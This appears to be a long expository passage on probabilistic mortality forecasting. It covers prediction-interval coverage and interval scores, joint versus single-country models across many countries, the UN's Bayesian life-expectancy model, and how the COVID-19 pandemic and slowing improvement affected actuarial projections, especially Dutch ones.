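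Such a formula accounts only for the errors the forecaster includes. Leaving out the error in the estimated drift would shrink the separate forecast's margin from 9.3 to 7.0, and the interval would contain the outcome only 67 percent of the time. *Stochastic mortality forecasts for Bangladesh* repeats an old criticism of Lee–Carter-type models, that their intervals are too narrow because they understate parameter uncertainty. It adds that smoothing the death rates first, as Hyndman and Ullah do, may narrow the intervals further.

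How fast an interval widens shows which errors it includes. *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements* gives an 80 percent interval for British women's life expectancy of 79 to 82 years in the tenth forecast year and 80 to 86 in the twenty-first. Random yearly shocks alone would widen the interval by 45 percent over that time, but it doubles, as it would if most of the uncertainty were about the trend.

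Forecasters can also build prediction intervals directly from past forecast errors. Tang and colleagues collect the errors that their model made at each age and horizon within the fitting period and draw from them at random, with replacement, to get a lower and an upper bound. They multiply both bounds by one factor, chosen so that 80 percent of the past errors lie between them, and add the results to the forecast. This bootstrap does not assume that errors are normally distributed, and it includes errors from a badly specified model as well as from random variation. At long horizons, however, it has few errors to draw from, because 41 years of data contain at most 31 ten-year forecasts, and most of those overlap. Each interval also applies to only one age, so a whole mortality curve will fall outside its 80 percent intervals at some age more than 20 percent of the time.

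Life expectancy depends nonlinearly on the death rates at all ages, so the forecaster instead simulates many possible futures, calculates life expectancy in each, and takes the 10th and 90th percentiles as the ends of an 80 percent interval. Bayesian versions also vary the model's parameters between simulated futures, according to how precisely the data determine them. For the multilevel functional model, Shang makes 20,000 draws, discards the first 10,000 and keeps every tenth of the rest, which leaves 1,000 futures. The draws vary the yearly scores and the size of the errors but hold the average curves and age patterns at their estimated values, so errors in those estimates don't widen the interval.

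### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of observed values that fall inside the intervals, so 80 percent intervals should have 80 percent coverage. Coverage alone is a poor guide to quality, since a forecaster could reach 80 percent by giving very wide intervals for four fifths of the forecasts and very narrow ones for the rest.

Tang and colleagues and Shang therefore use the interval score of Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, which adds a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from l to u, an observed value y and a stated probability of 1 − α,

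S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l

S = u − l if y is inside the interval

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

A lower score is better. For an 80 percent interval α is 0.2, so a miss costs ten times its distance from the interval.

Suppose one forecaster gives an interval of 900 to 1,100 deaths per 100,000 and another gives 950 to 1,050. Each interval's score is its width plus 10 times the distance by which the observed rate falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the observed rate is 1,000, the first scores 200 and the second 100. If it is 1,130, the first scores 200 + 10 × 30 = 500 and the second 100 + 10 × 80 = 900. The narrower interval scores better on average only if it contains the outcome often enough.

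The next table shows the average score when forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The central forecast is the same in every row, and only the width of the 80 percent interval changes.

| Width of the interval | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 48% | 4.44 |
| Three quarters | 66% | 3.72 |
| Correct | 80% | 3.51 |
| One and a half times | 95% | 4.05 |
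| Double | 99% | 5.16 |

A model can improve prediction intervals much more than point forecasts. If a method reduced every error by 5 percent and narrowed the intervals to match, the RMSFE and the interval score would both fall by 5 percent. But replacing intervals twice the correct width with correct ones would cut the score by 32 percent without changing the point forecast. Separate models tend to produce intervals that are too wide in countries with jagged records, such as Denmark.

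### Thirty-two countries in groups

Tang and colleagues computed interval scores for the same forecasts of 2001 to 2010 they used to test point accuracy. The table gives the percentage change in the 80 percent interval score relative to a Hyndman–Ullah model fitted to each country alone, calculated from their published averages.

| Horizon | Women, first groups | Women, final groups | Men, first groups | Men, final groups | Both sexes combined, first groups | Both sexes combined, final groups |
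|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −8 | −9 | −8 | −26 | +2 | −8 |
| 3 years | −12 | −14 | −13 | −26 | −3 | −10 |
| 5 years | −12 | −19 | −17 | −36 | −4 | −7 |
| 7 years | −15 | −24 | −22 | −41 | −11 | −13 |
| 10 years | −10 | −31 | −29 | −36 | −17 | −19 |
| Average, 1 to 10 | −13 | −24 | −22 | −37 | −9 | −13 |

With the final groups, the average score fell by 24 percent for women and 37 percent for men, although the RMSFE fell by only 5 to 7 percent. For women, the reduction in score grew from 9 percent at a one-year horizon to 31 percent at ten years. The ten-year figures again come from forecasts with a single starting year.

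For the first groups for women, the joint model's point forecasts were almost 10 percent worse than the single-country forecasts at ten years, but its interval score was 10 percent better. Some of the improvement in intervals from joint modelling therefore probably reflects poor single-country intervals rather than better knowledge of where mortality was heading.

The oldest ages dominate the interval score less than the RMSFE because the interval score does not square the errors. If errors were equally large at all ages, a correct 80 percent interval would score about 3.5 times the RMSFE. The single-country model's one-year score for women was only 0.76 times its RMSFE, so errors at most ages must be far smaller than the RMSFE suggests. Joint modelling may help more at those ages than the point forecast results show.

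The single-country score for women quadrupled between the one-year and ten-year horizons, while the RMSFE rose by only 22 percent. Errors at younger ages may have grown quickly without affecting the RMSFE much, or the single-country intervals may have widened more than they needed to. Tang and colleagues report only interval scores. Coverage would help distinguish these explanations and would show whether the joint intervals contained 80 percent of the outcomes or scored better while still missing too many.

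### Men, women and Australian states

Shang's test on men and women in 16 countries allows the same comparison over horizons of up to 30 years. Each row of the table shows the effect of replacing separate models for the two sexes with a linked model of the same family. Negative figures mean the linked model did better.

| Change of model | Forecast | Women, RMSFE | Women, interval score | Men, RMSFE | Men, interval score |
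|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyndman–Ullah to multilevel | Death rates | +13% | +20% | −8% | −17% |
| Hyndman–Ullah to multilevel | Life expectancy | +7% | −4% | −27% | −41% |
| Lee–Carter to Li–Lee | Death rates | +5% | −27% | −22% | −58% |
| Lee–Carter to Li–Lee | Life expectancy | +28% | +72% | −35% | −84% |

For men, linking the sexes always improved the intervals more than it improved the point forecasts. For women, interval accuracy and point accuracy moved in opposite directions in two of the four rows, so a forecaster who chose a model for women by its RMSFE could get the worse intervals.

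The 84 percent gain in the last row reflects a weak baseline more than a benefit from joint modelling. For men's life expectancy, Lee–Carter had an average interval score of 55.5 years and an average absolute error of 3.0 years. An interval of zero width placed at the point forecast would have scored about 30, so the Lee–Carter intervals must have been extremely wide or badly placed, and almost any alternative would have looked like a large improvement.

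Pooling regions gave more consistent results. For the six Australian states, the best version of Shang's multilevel model cut the interval score for death rates by 59 percent and the RMSFE by 41 percent relative to separate models. For life expectancy, the reductions were 36 and 27 percent.

### The United Nations' model

The United Nations bases its probabilistic projections on a model by Adrian Raftery and colleagues that pools the pace of improvement across countries. It forecasts life expectancy at birth directly. As Clark describes it, the gain over five years depends on the level a country has already reached, through a curve called a double logistic. In simplified form,

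gain = k·L₁(e) + (z − k)·L₂(e) + shock

Here e is current life expectancy, and L₁ and L₂ are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1 as e increases, with L₂ rising at higher values of e than L₁. Gains are small when life expectancy is low, approach k as L₁ rises, and settle at a long-run pace z once L₂ has also risen. The size of the shocks also depends on e.

Each country has its own version of the curve, but the model partially pools the trend by assuming that all countries' parameters come from one world distribution, which it estimates along with them. Each simulated future uses a different plausible z, so the interval includes uncertainty about the trend as well as future shocks. The method first simulates women's life expectancy, then simulates the gap between the sexes to obtain men's.

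Rabbi and Mazzuco ran the model on their high-mortality countries. It forecast rising life expectancy even for Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, where most of their other models had predicted a fall for women. The world distribution influenced these forecasts more than the countries' own recent history did.

Shang also compared the prediction intervals from this Bayesian method and the multilevel model, using data up to 1979. The table gives the average 80 percent interval scores for life expectancy, in years, over 16 countries.

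| Year forecast | Women, multilevel | Women, Bayesian | Men, multilevel | Men, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 3.67 | 2.18 | 2.91 | 2.98 |
| 1989 | 5.28 | 3.02 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| 1994 | 8.54 | 3.84 | 5.56 | 5.29 |
| 1999 | 10.41 | 4.57 | 7.47 | 6.64 |
| 2004 | 15.83 | 5.27 | 10.16 | 9.54 |
| 2009 | 18.46 | 5.83 | 12.02 | 11.90 |

For men, the multilevel model had the smaller point error in every year, but Shang concludes that the Bayesian method gave better intervals. The difference is slight, since the multilevel model's interval score was an eighth higher in 1999 but only 1 percent higher in 2009. For women, the Bayesian interval score in 2009 was 68 percent lower and the point error was 66 percent lower, so the better intervals came mostly from a better central forecast.

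For American women in 2009, the multilevel point forecast must have been outside its own prediction interval. The forecast missed by 4.53 years, but the interval score was only 4.04, and an interval score is always at least as large as the distance from the outcome to any point in the interval. The comparison for women may therefore partly reflect how Shang calculated the intervals.

Shang does not report coverage, but the scores for individual countries allow a rough count. When an outcome falls inside the interval, the score equals the interval's width, which grows smoothly with the horizon, so a sudden jump in a country's score indicates a miss. By this count, the Bayesian 80 percent intervals for 2009 contained nearly all of the 16 outcomes for women but only about half of those for men. The intervals were probably too wide for women and too narrow for men. This evidence is weak, though,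 because the data cover 16 rich countries over the same 30 years, and one unexpected change shared by most of them could account for all the misses.

### When joint intervals are too narrow

The clearest published figures on coverage come from two joint models by Clark. *Multi-dimensional Mortality* (Clark, 2026) tests the first, which moves each country's drift towards a target that gives 80 percent weight to the average drift of all countries and 20 percent to the country's own. Clark forecast life expectancy up to 15 years ahead from six starting years between 1960 and 2010, making 1,934 forecasts. The second model is the flow field, whose forecasts depend on a country's level of mortality.

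| Model | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Drift target, original intervals | 75.7% | 86.9% |
| Drift target, intervals widened by a factor of 1.57 | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Flow field, intervals adjusted to past errors | 89.3% | 94.9% |

The original 95 percent intervals missed 13 percent of the outcomes instead of 5 percent. One likely cause is that the calculation treats the drift target as a known constant, so the intervals account for future changes in the drift but not for error in estimating that target.

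Widening every interval by the same factor left the 80 percent intervals containing too many outcomes and the 95 percent intervals still containing slightly too few. This happens when most errors are modest and a few are very large, because a factor big enough for the large errors is too big for the modest ones. In the flow field, interval width depends only on the horizon, so Sweden and Russia get equally wide intervals 20 years ahead. For both models, Clark calculated the adjustment and the coverage from the same errors, so coverage in later years could be lower.

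Clark does not report coverage for separate Lee–Carter or Hyndman–Ullah models in these tests. The results show that joint intervals can be overconfident, but not that they are more overconfident than separate ones.

Pooling can cause overconfidence, as the earlier illustration shows. In the case of 20 countries whose true drifts differ (τ = 0.2), a forecaster who assumes every country has the average drift will calculate an error variance of 31.1 at 30 years, but the true variance is 65.3. The forecaster's 80 percent intervals would contain 79 percent of outcomes at one year, 73 percent at ten and 62 percent at thirty, so a test over a few years would not reveal the problem.

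Assuming that deviations from the common trend are temporary also narrows the intervals. In the SAINT-type example, the country with jagged mortality had a 30-year variance of 63.0 because its deviations faded. If the same yearly deviations were permanent, the variance would be 112.5, and an 80 percent interval from the model that assumes they fade would contain the outcome 66 percent of the time. A coherent model's long-range intervals are therefore narrow partly because it assumes that deviations are stationary, and the evidence for that is mixed.

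The choice of group adds another source of error, which the intervals usually omit because forecasters treat the grouping as certain. Combining models is one remedy. *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries* uses an ensemble that weights each model by how well it predicted withheld data for that country and sex, so its intervals reflect uncertainty about which model is right. An ensemble of joint and separate models would give the widest intervals to countries whose own trend differs most from the group's, where a joint model is also most likely to fail.

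### Adding up countries

A reinsurer with annuities in 20 countries, or an agency that forecasts deaths for a whole region, needs a prediction interval for the total across countries. The width of that interval depends on how the countries' errors are correlated, which separate forecasts do not estimate. If every country's error has variance V and any two errors have correlation r, the error in the average over N countries has variance V[r + (1 − r)/N], the same formula as for an average of estimated drifts.

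With 20 countries and independent errors, the standard deviation of the average error is 22 percent of a single country's. With a correlation of 0.5 between countries, it is 72 percent, so the correct interval for the average is more than three times as wide as one that assumes independence.

Under a common-trend model, the correlation between countries' forecast errors is much higher at long horizons. In the jagged example, 52.5 of the 30-year variance of 63.0 comes from the trend that all countries share, which gives a correlation of 0.83. The average over 20 such countries has a variance of 53.0. Assuming independent errors would give a variance of 3.2, and the resulting 80 percent interval would contain the outcome only about a quarter of the time. Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends of the national intervals gives an interval that is too wide, because it treats the errors as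 perfectly correlated. A better method is to simulate all the countries together, add them up within each simulated future, and take the percentiles of the totals.

Pooling drifts also correlates the countries' forecast errors, even when their shocks are independent. If the forecaster gives all 20 countries their average drift, every forecast contains the same error in that average. At 30 years, each country's error variance is 31.1. Treating the errors as independent gives the 20-country average a variance of 1.6, but the true variance is 2.6. An 80 percent interval for the average based on the smaller variance would have 68 percent coverage, even though each national interval was correct.

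Separate forecasts give the 20-country average the same variance of 2.6. If the countries are equally large, pooling their drifts does not change the central forecast of the total, because the sum of 20 separate drifts equals 20 times their average. Pooling makes the forecasts for individual countries more accurate, but not the forecast of the total.

The shared part of the error cancels in the difference between two countries' forecasts. An investor in a bond like Kortis who treated the 30-year errors of two jagged countries as independent would calculate a variance of 126 for the gap between them. The common-trend model gives 21, which makes the interval about 60 percent narrower. The narrower interval is correct only if the two countries' deviations from the trend fade.

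## Shocks and changes of trend that countries share

Pooling averages out one country's bad year, but the variance formula showed that it does not average out a year that is bad everywhere. COVID-19 made 2020 such a year. A slowdown in mortality improvement that many countries share does not average out either, and its effect lasts longer.

### A shock in the last year of data

Suppose log death rates fall by 0.015 a year in each of 20 countries, and a forecaster has 40 yearly changes. In the last year an epidemic raises the log rates by 0.10, which is about a 10 percent rise in death rates, and then disappears. The estimated drift is the last log rate minus the first, divided by 40, so the estimated yearly fall is 0.0125 instead of 0.015. The forecast also starts 0.10 too high. After 30 years the two errors add up to 0.10 + 30 × 0.0025 = 0.175, so the forecast death rates are 19 percent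 too high.

| Where the epidemic strikes | Drift used | Affected countries, 30 years ahead | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | Own | 19% too high | Correct |
| One country | Average of 20 | 11% too high | 0.4% too high |
| All 20 countries | Own | 19% too high | – |
| All 20 countries | Average of 20 | 19% too high | – |

If only one of the 20 countries has the epidemic, pooling cuts the resulting error in its drift to a twentieth and adds an error of that size to the drift of each of the other 19. If all of them have it, the average drift has the same error as each country's own. Partial pooling doesn't help either, because it mixes two estimates that contain the same error. Comparing countries would not reveal the problem, since all the estimated drifts move by the same amount and their spread stays the same.

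The epidemic also widens the prediction intervals. If yearly shocks normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, a single jump of 0.10 raises the estimated standard deviation to about 0.0255 and makes every interval 27 percent wider. Once death rates return to their old path, the estimated drift is right again, but the return is a second large change that leaves the intervals about 50 percent too wide.

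### What one pandemic year did to a joint model

Robben, Antonio and Devriendt (2021), in *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock*, measured these effects in a Li–Lee model that forecasts Belgian mortality with a common trend from 13 European countries. They added 2020 to data that began in 1988 and tried different ways of handling that year. The table gives the drift of the common index for men and the life expectancy of a Belgian boy born in 2020, allowing for future improvements in mortality.

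| Treatment of 2020 | Drift | Life expectancy, years | Width of 99% interval, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, data to 2018 or 2019 | −0.229 | 89.9 | 3.4 |
| No weight in the drift, but forecast starts from 2020 | −0.232 | 89.3 | 3.4 |
| Full weight in the drift | −0.201 | 88.1 | 5.6 |
| 2019 death rates used in place of 2020 | −0.218 | 89.9 | 3.1 |
| Full weight, forecast starts from observed 2020 rates | −0.205 | 87.1 | 5.2 |

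Giving 2020 full weight instead of none shrinks the drift by 13 percent. These figures imply that the index rose by about 0.75 in 2020, undoing more than three years of normal improvement. The weight on that one year out of 33 changes the boy's forecast life expectancy by almost three years.

The third and fifth rows have nearly the same drift but differ by a year of life expectancy, because the Li–Lee index has its largest effect on young people's death rates, while COVID-19 mainly killed the old. When Robben and colleagues used the index to model the pandemic, the fitted rates for 2020 were too high for the young and too low for the old. Starting the forecast from the observed rates corrected this, but it carried the excess deaths among the old into the forecast.

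Countries also suffered unequally in 2020, which distorted the part of the model that describes each country's deviation from the common trend. For Belgian women, the estimated share of a deviation that persists into the next year rose from 0.887 with no weight on 2020 to 0.994 with full weight. After ten years, 94 percent of a deviation would remain instead of 30 percent, so one unusual year almost removed the return to the common trend that keeps the forecasts coherent.

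### Giving the pandemic its own term

Leaving 2020 out is the simplest remedy, and British actuaries did so in the 2020 version of their standard model. van Berkum, Melenberg and Vellekoop (2022), in *Estimating the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic using granular mortality data*, instead kept the pandemic years but separated them from the trend. They fitted a Li–Lee model to Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain and the Netherlands for 1970 to 2019. They then used weekly deaths from 2020 and 2021 to estimate an extra term for each country, with its own age pattern. Its size X in later years follows

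X(2021+h) = η^h X(2021) + (1 − η^h) X_∞

where η sets how quickly the effect changes and X_∞ is its final value. If X_∞ is zero, the pandemic effect fades away. A value of a quarter of X(2021) leaves a permanent burden similar to that of influenza, and a negative value means that the survivors are healthier than the population was before. They had no data from which to estimate η and set it to 0.5 for illustration. For Dutch men, the gap between their best and worst scenarios grew to about one year of life expectancy by around 2040.

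Dutch pension funds have relied on a similar model. Every two years the Royal Dutch Actuarial Association publishes a projection from a Li–Lee model of the Netherlands and other prosperous European countries. For the 2022 edition, it estimated the common trend from data up to 2019 and added a pandemic effect for Dutch people aged 55 and over that halved every year. The next edition, Koninklijk Actuarieel Genootschap's *Prognosetafel AG2024* (2024), compares that forecast with observed mortality.

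| Life expectancy in 2023, years | Forecast in 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Men, at birth | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| Women, at birth | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Men, at 65 | 18.9 | 18.8 |
| Women, at 65 | 21.6 | 20.9 |

The forecast was too optimistic on all four measures. Dropping the pandemic years would have made it worse, because the extra term could only lower the forecast. Likewise, death rates after 2022 for women aged 70 to 74 in French regions were still outside the 95 percent bounds of a model fitted to 1990–2019, according to *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025).

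In response, the association let the effect shrink by 25 percent a year, so that about a quarter of it remains in the fifth year instead of 3 percent. This barely affects long-range forecasts. It lowers life expectancy for people born in 2025 by less than 0.1 years and a typical fund's pension liabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, although liabilities for 85-year-olds fall by about 1 percent.

Assuming that a mortality shock fades at a single rate may be too simple, because excess deaths from different causes declined at different speeds. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, examined American men from 2020 to 2023. Excess deaths in the category that includes COVID-19 peaked in 2021 and then dropped sharply. Those from circulatory disease and from external causes such as accidents peaked in 2021 or 2022 and declined more slowly.

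### Four treatments compared on later data

Nalmpatian (2026), in *Advanced Approaches in Mortality Modeling with Application on Complex Data Situations*, compared several treatments with death rates observed in 2022 and 2023. The model covers Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States from 1990. For each country and sex, it describes log death rates by a smooth surface over age and year. People born in the same year lie along a diagonal of this surface, so it includes effects of age, period and birth cohort without having to separate them, which is impossible to do uniquely because birth year is always year minus age. An additional term measures the effect of 2020 and 2021 in each country. Nalmpatian tried four versions:

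1. The model uses data up to 2019, and COVID-19 has no later effect.
2. The full effect of 2020 and 2021 continues.
3. The effect shrinks exponentially.
4. The model uses data up to 2019, with an adjustment for the people who died early in 2020 and 2021.

No version was best for every age group and country. The shrinking effect did well for middle-aged people, and both the shrinking and the continuing effects did well for older people. In Italy and the Netherlands, ignoring the pandemic worked best for the young, and none of the versions accurately forecast death rates for people under 20. Among 80-year-olds, Dutch death rates followed the continuing effect, while Italian and American rates were closer to the shrinking one. The Dutch result agrees with the slow recovery that the actuaries had failed to predict.

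Two years of data can't show whether an effect that lasted through both years will fade within ten. The comparison also favours the second and third versions, which use data up to 2021 and so forecast one and two years ahead, while the other two forecast three and four years ahead. Countries share only the model's constant term, so the comparison tests pandemic assumptions and barely tests pooling. Nalmpatian also reports that the model forecasts better than Lee–Carter, but the model's errors are measured over 2016 to 2019 and Lee–Carter's over 2011 to 2019, a longer and harder test.

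Another option is to allow for future pandemics. The model in *Catastrophe Risk in a Stochastic Multi-Population Mortality Model* (2023) switches at random between ordinary years and years with a shock. Its median forecasts for the Netherlands are about the same as those of the Dutch actuaries' 2020 projection, but its intervals are wider. The model suits insurers who need to know how bad a single year could be.

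### When improvement slows in many countries

A change of trend is harder to see than a pandemic. It may take a decade to distinguish from a run of bad years, and pooling countries' data gives no protection if the whole group shares the change. Suppose death rates in every country fall by 2 percent a year for 40 years and by 1 percent a year after that. A forecaster with 50 years of data, ten of them after the change, will estimate an average fall of 1.8 percent a year. Forecast death rates 30 years ahead will then be about 21 percent too low in every country.

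Using only the last 20 years would reduce the error to 14 percent. A single country's drift is noisy over so short a period, but joint modelling can help indirectly by replacing old data with data from other countries. By the earlier formula, if countries have the same true drift and their shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the average drift of 20 countries over 20 years is about as precise as one country's over 40. However, the shorter period makes the estimate more sensitive to shocks at the end of the record, since an epidemic in the last year shifts a 20-year drift twice as much as a 40-year one.

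Mortality improvement slowed in several rich countries after about 2010. In the United States, Liu and Zhou found that men's remaining life expectancy at 35 rose from about 40 years in 1995 to 43.5 in 2010, then stayed nearly flat until 2019. Women's followed a similar path. Both fell sharply in 2020 and 2021 and were still well below their earlier levels in 2023.

The best evidence on forecasts made before a change of trend is about single-country models. Duerst and colleagues compared the yearly gain in life expectancy in the forecast years with the gain in the fitting years. Lee–Carter forecasts were too low when gains sped up, by as much as 70 percent in the worst historical cases, and too high when gains slowed, by up to 40 percent.

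Joint models also extrapolate past trends. Most of the tests that favour them end between 2010 and 2015, so they include few years of the slowdown in mortality decline. Pooling seems to have helped little when men's mortality began to fall faster after 1979, since the United Nations' forecast intervals for men were probably too narrow.

The Dutch projections have become a test case for the slowdown in life expectancy gains. According to *Dutch actuarial projections do not yet reflect slowdown in life expectancy gains* (2024), a press release from the pensions consultancy LCP, the 2024 edition assumes much longer lives than plausible alternatives do. McDonald (2024), in *How wrong is your mortality projection model*, also points out that two models used in the Dutch industry give very different results. McDonald heads LCP's longevity team, so the two sources are not independent.

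In slides, McDonald compares the Dutch joint model with the British actuaries' model fitted to Dutch data alone. Pooling may not account for the whole gap between their forecasts, because the British model also starts in 1983 instead of 1970, includes effects of birth cohort and handles the pandemic differently. Statistics Netherlands' 2023 forecast of life expectancy at 65 gives the joint model some support, as it is within about 0.1 years of that model's forecast. But the agency also draws on other countries' data, so both forecasts could be wrong for the same reason.

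### Reversals in eastern Europe

After 1990, mortality rose in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine and fell in most other eastern European countries. For men, a separate model for each country, fitted before the break, would have extended the earlier stagnation, while a joint model with a trend shared with western Europe would have predicted steady improvement. Both forecasts would have been too optimistic for Russia, the joint one more so, but for Czechia the joint forecast would have been much closer than the separate one. The data available in 1989 gave little indication of which path each country would follow.

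A common trend taken from the eastern countries alone later led to the opposite error. Rabbi and Mazzuco's Li–Lee model projected that the crisis would continue to 2050, although women's life expectancy in Russia had been rising since the mid-2000s.

### Temporary stagnation or lasting departure

When mortality improvement slows in only one country, forecasters must decide whether that country's forecast should return to the group trend. In the 1990s, death rates among Danish women aged 60 to 70 rose slightly while those elsewhere fell. Jarner and Dengsøe regard such episodes as temporary. A common trend corrects for them, while a separate Lee–Carter model projects them forward. Later evidence favours the common trend in this case, since pairing Denmark with Japan greatly improved forecasts that started in the 1990s. Statistics Netherlands' *Forecast life expectancy for 65-year-olds in 2031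 is 21 years* (2025) gives the same reason for using other countries' data, namely that local fluctuations then have less effect on the forecast.

Dutch women are a counterexample because their life expectancy is forecast to stay below the European average. The University of Amsterdam's *Dutch growth in life expectancy below expectations* (2020) reports that in 2020 Dutch actuaries cut their forecast of life expectancy for babies born in 2021 by about a year, to just under 92 years for girls and slightly over 89 for boys. The revision did not include COVID-19. DutchNews' *Life expectancy for Dutch goes down, pension funds benefit* (2020) attributes the revision mainly to a model change that allowed the gap between Dutch women and the European average to persist. Lower life expectancy makes pensions cost less, and the average fund's ratio of assets to obligations rose by about 2 percentage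 points. In the actuaries' 2024 forecast, the women's gap stays roughly constant.

Van Berkum and colleagues also found that their five countries' deviations from the common trend were not stationary. They modelled the deviations as random walks and set the drifts to zero, because none differed significantly from zero. Each country's central forecast therefore keeps its present distance from the group. Nobody knows whether these gaps will close or grow, and keeping them constant is a compromise between the two.

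Dutch life expectancy fell by 0.7 years between 2019 and 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic, and by 2023 it had regained about 0.4. APG's *Once it goes up, the state pension can't come down again* (2024) reports Statistics Netherlands' view that other European countries have recovered more, so at least part of the shortfall is specific to the Netherlands. The Dutch actuaries assume that the shortfall will almost disappear within 17 years, but Statistics Netherlands' *Life expectancy forecast for 65-year-olds* (2024) assumes that life expectancy will never fully return to the path projected before the pandemic.
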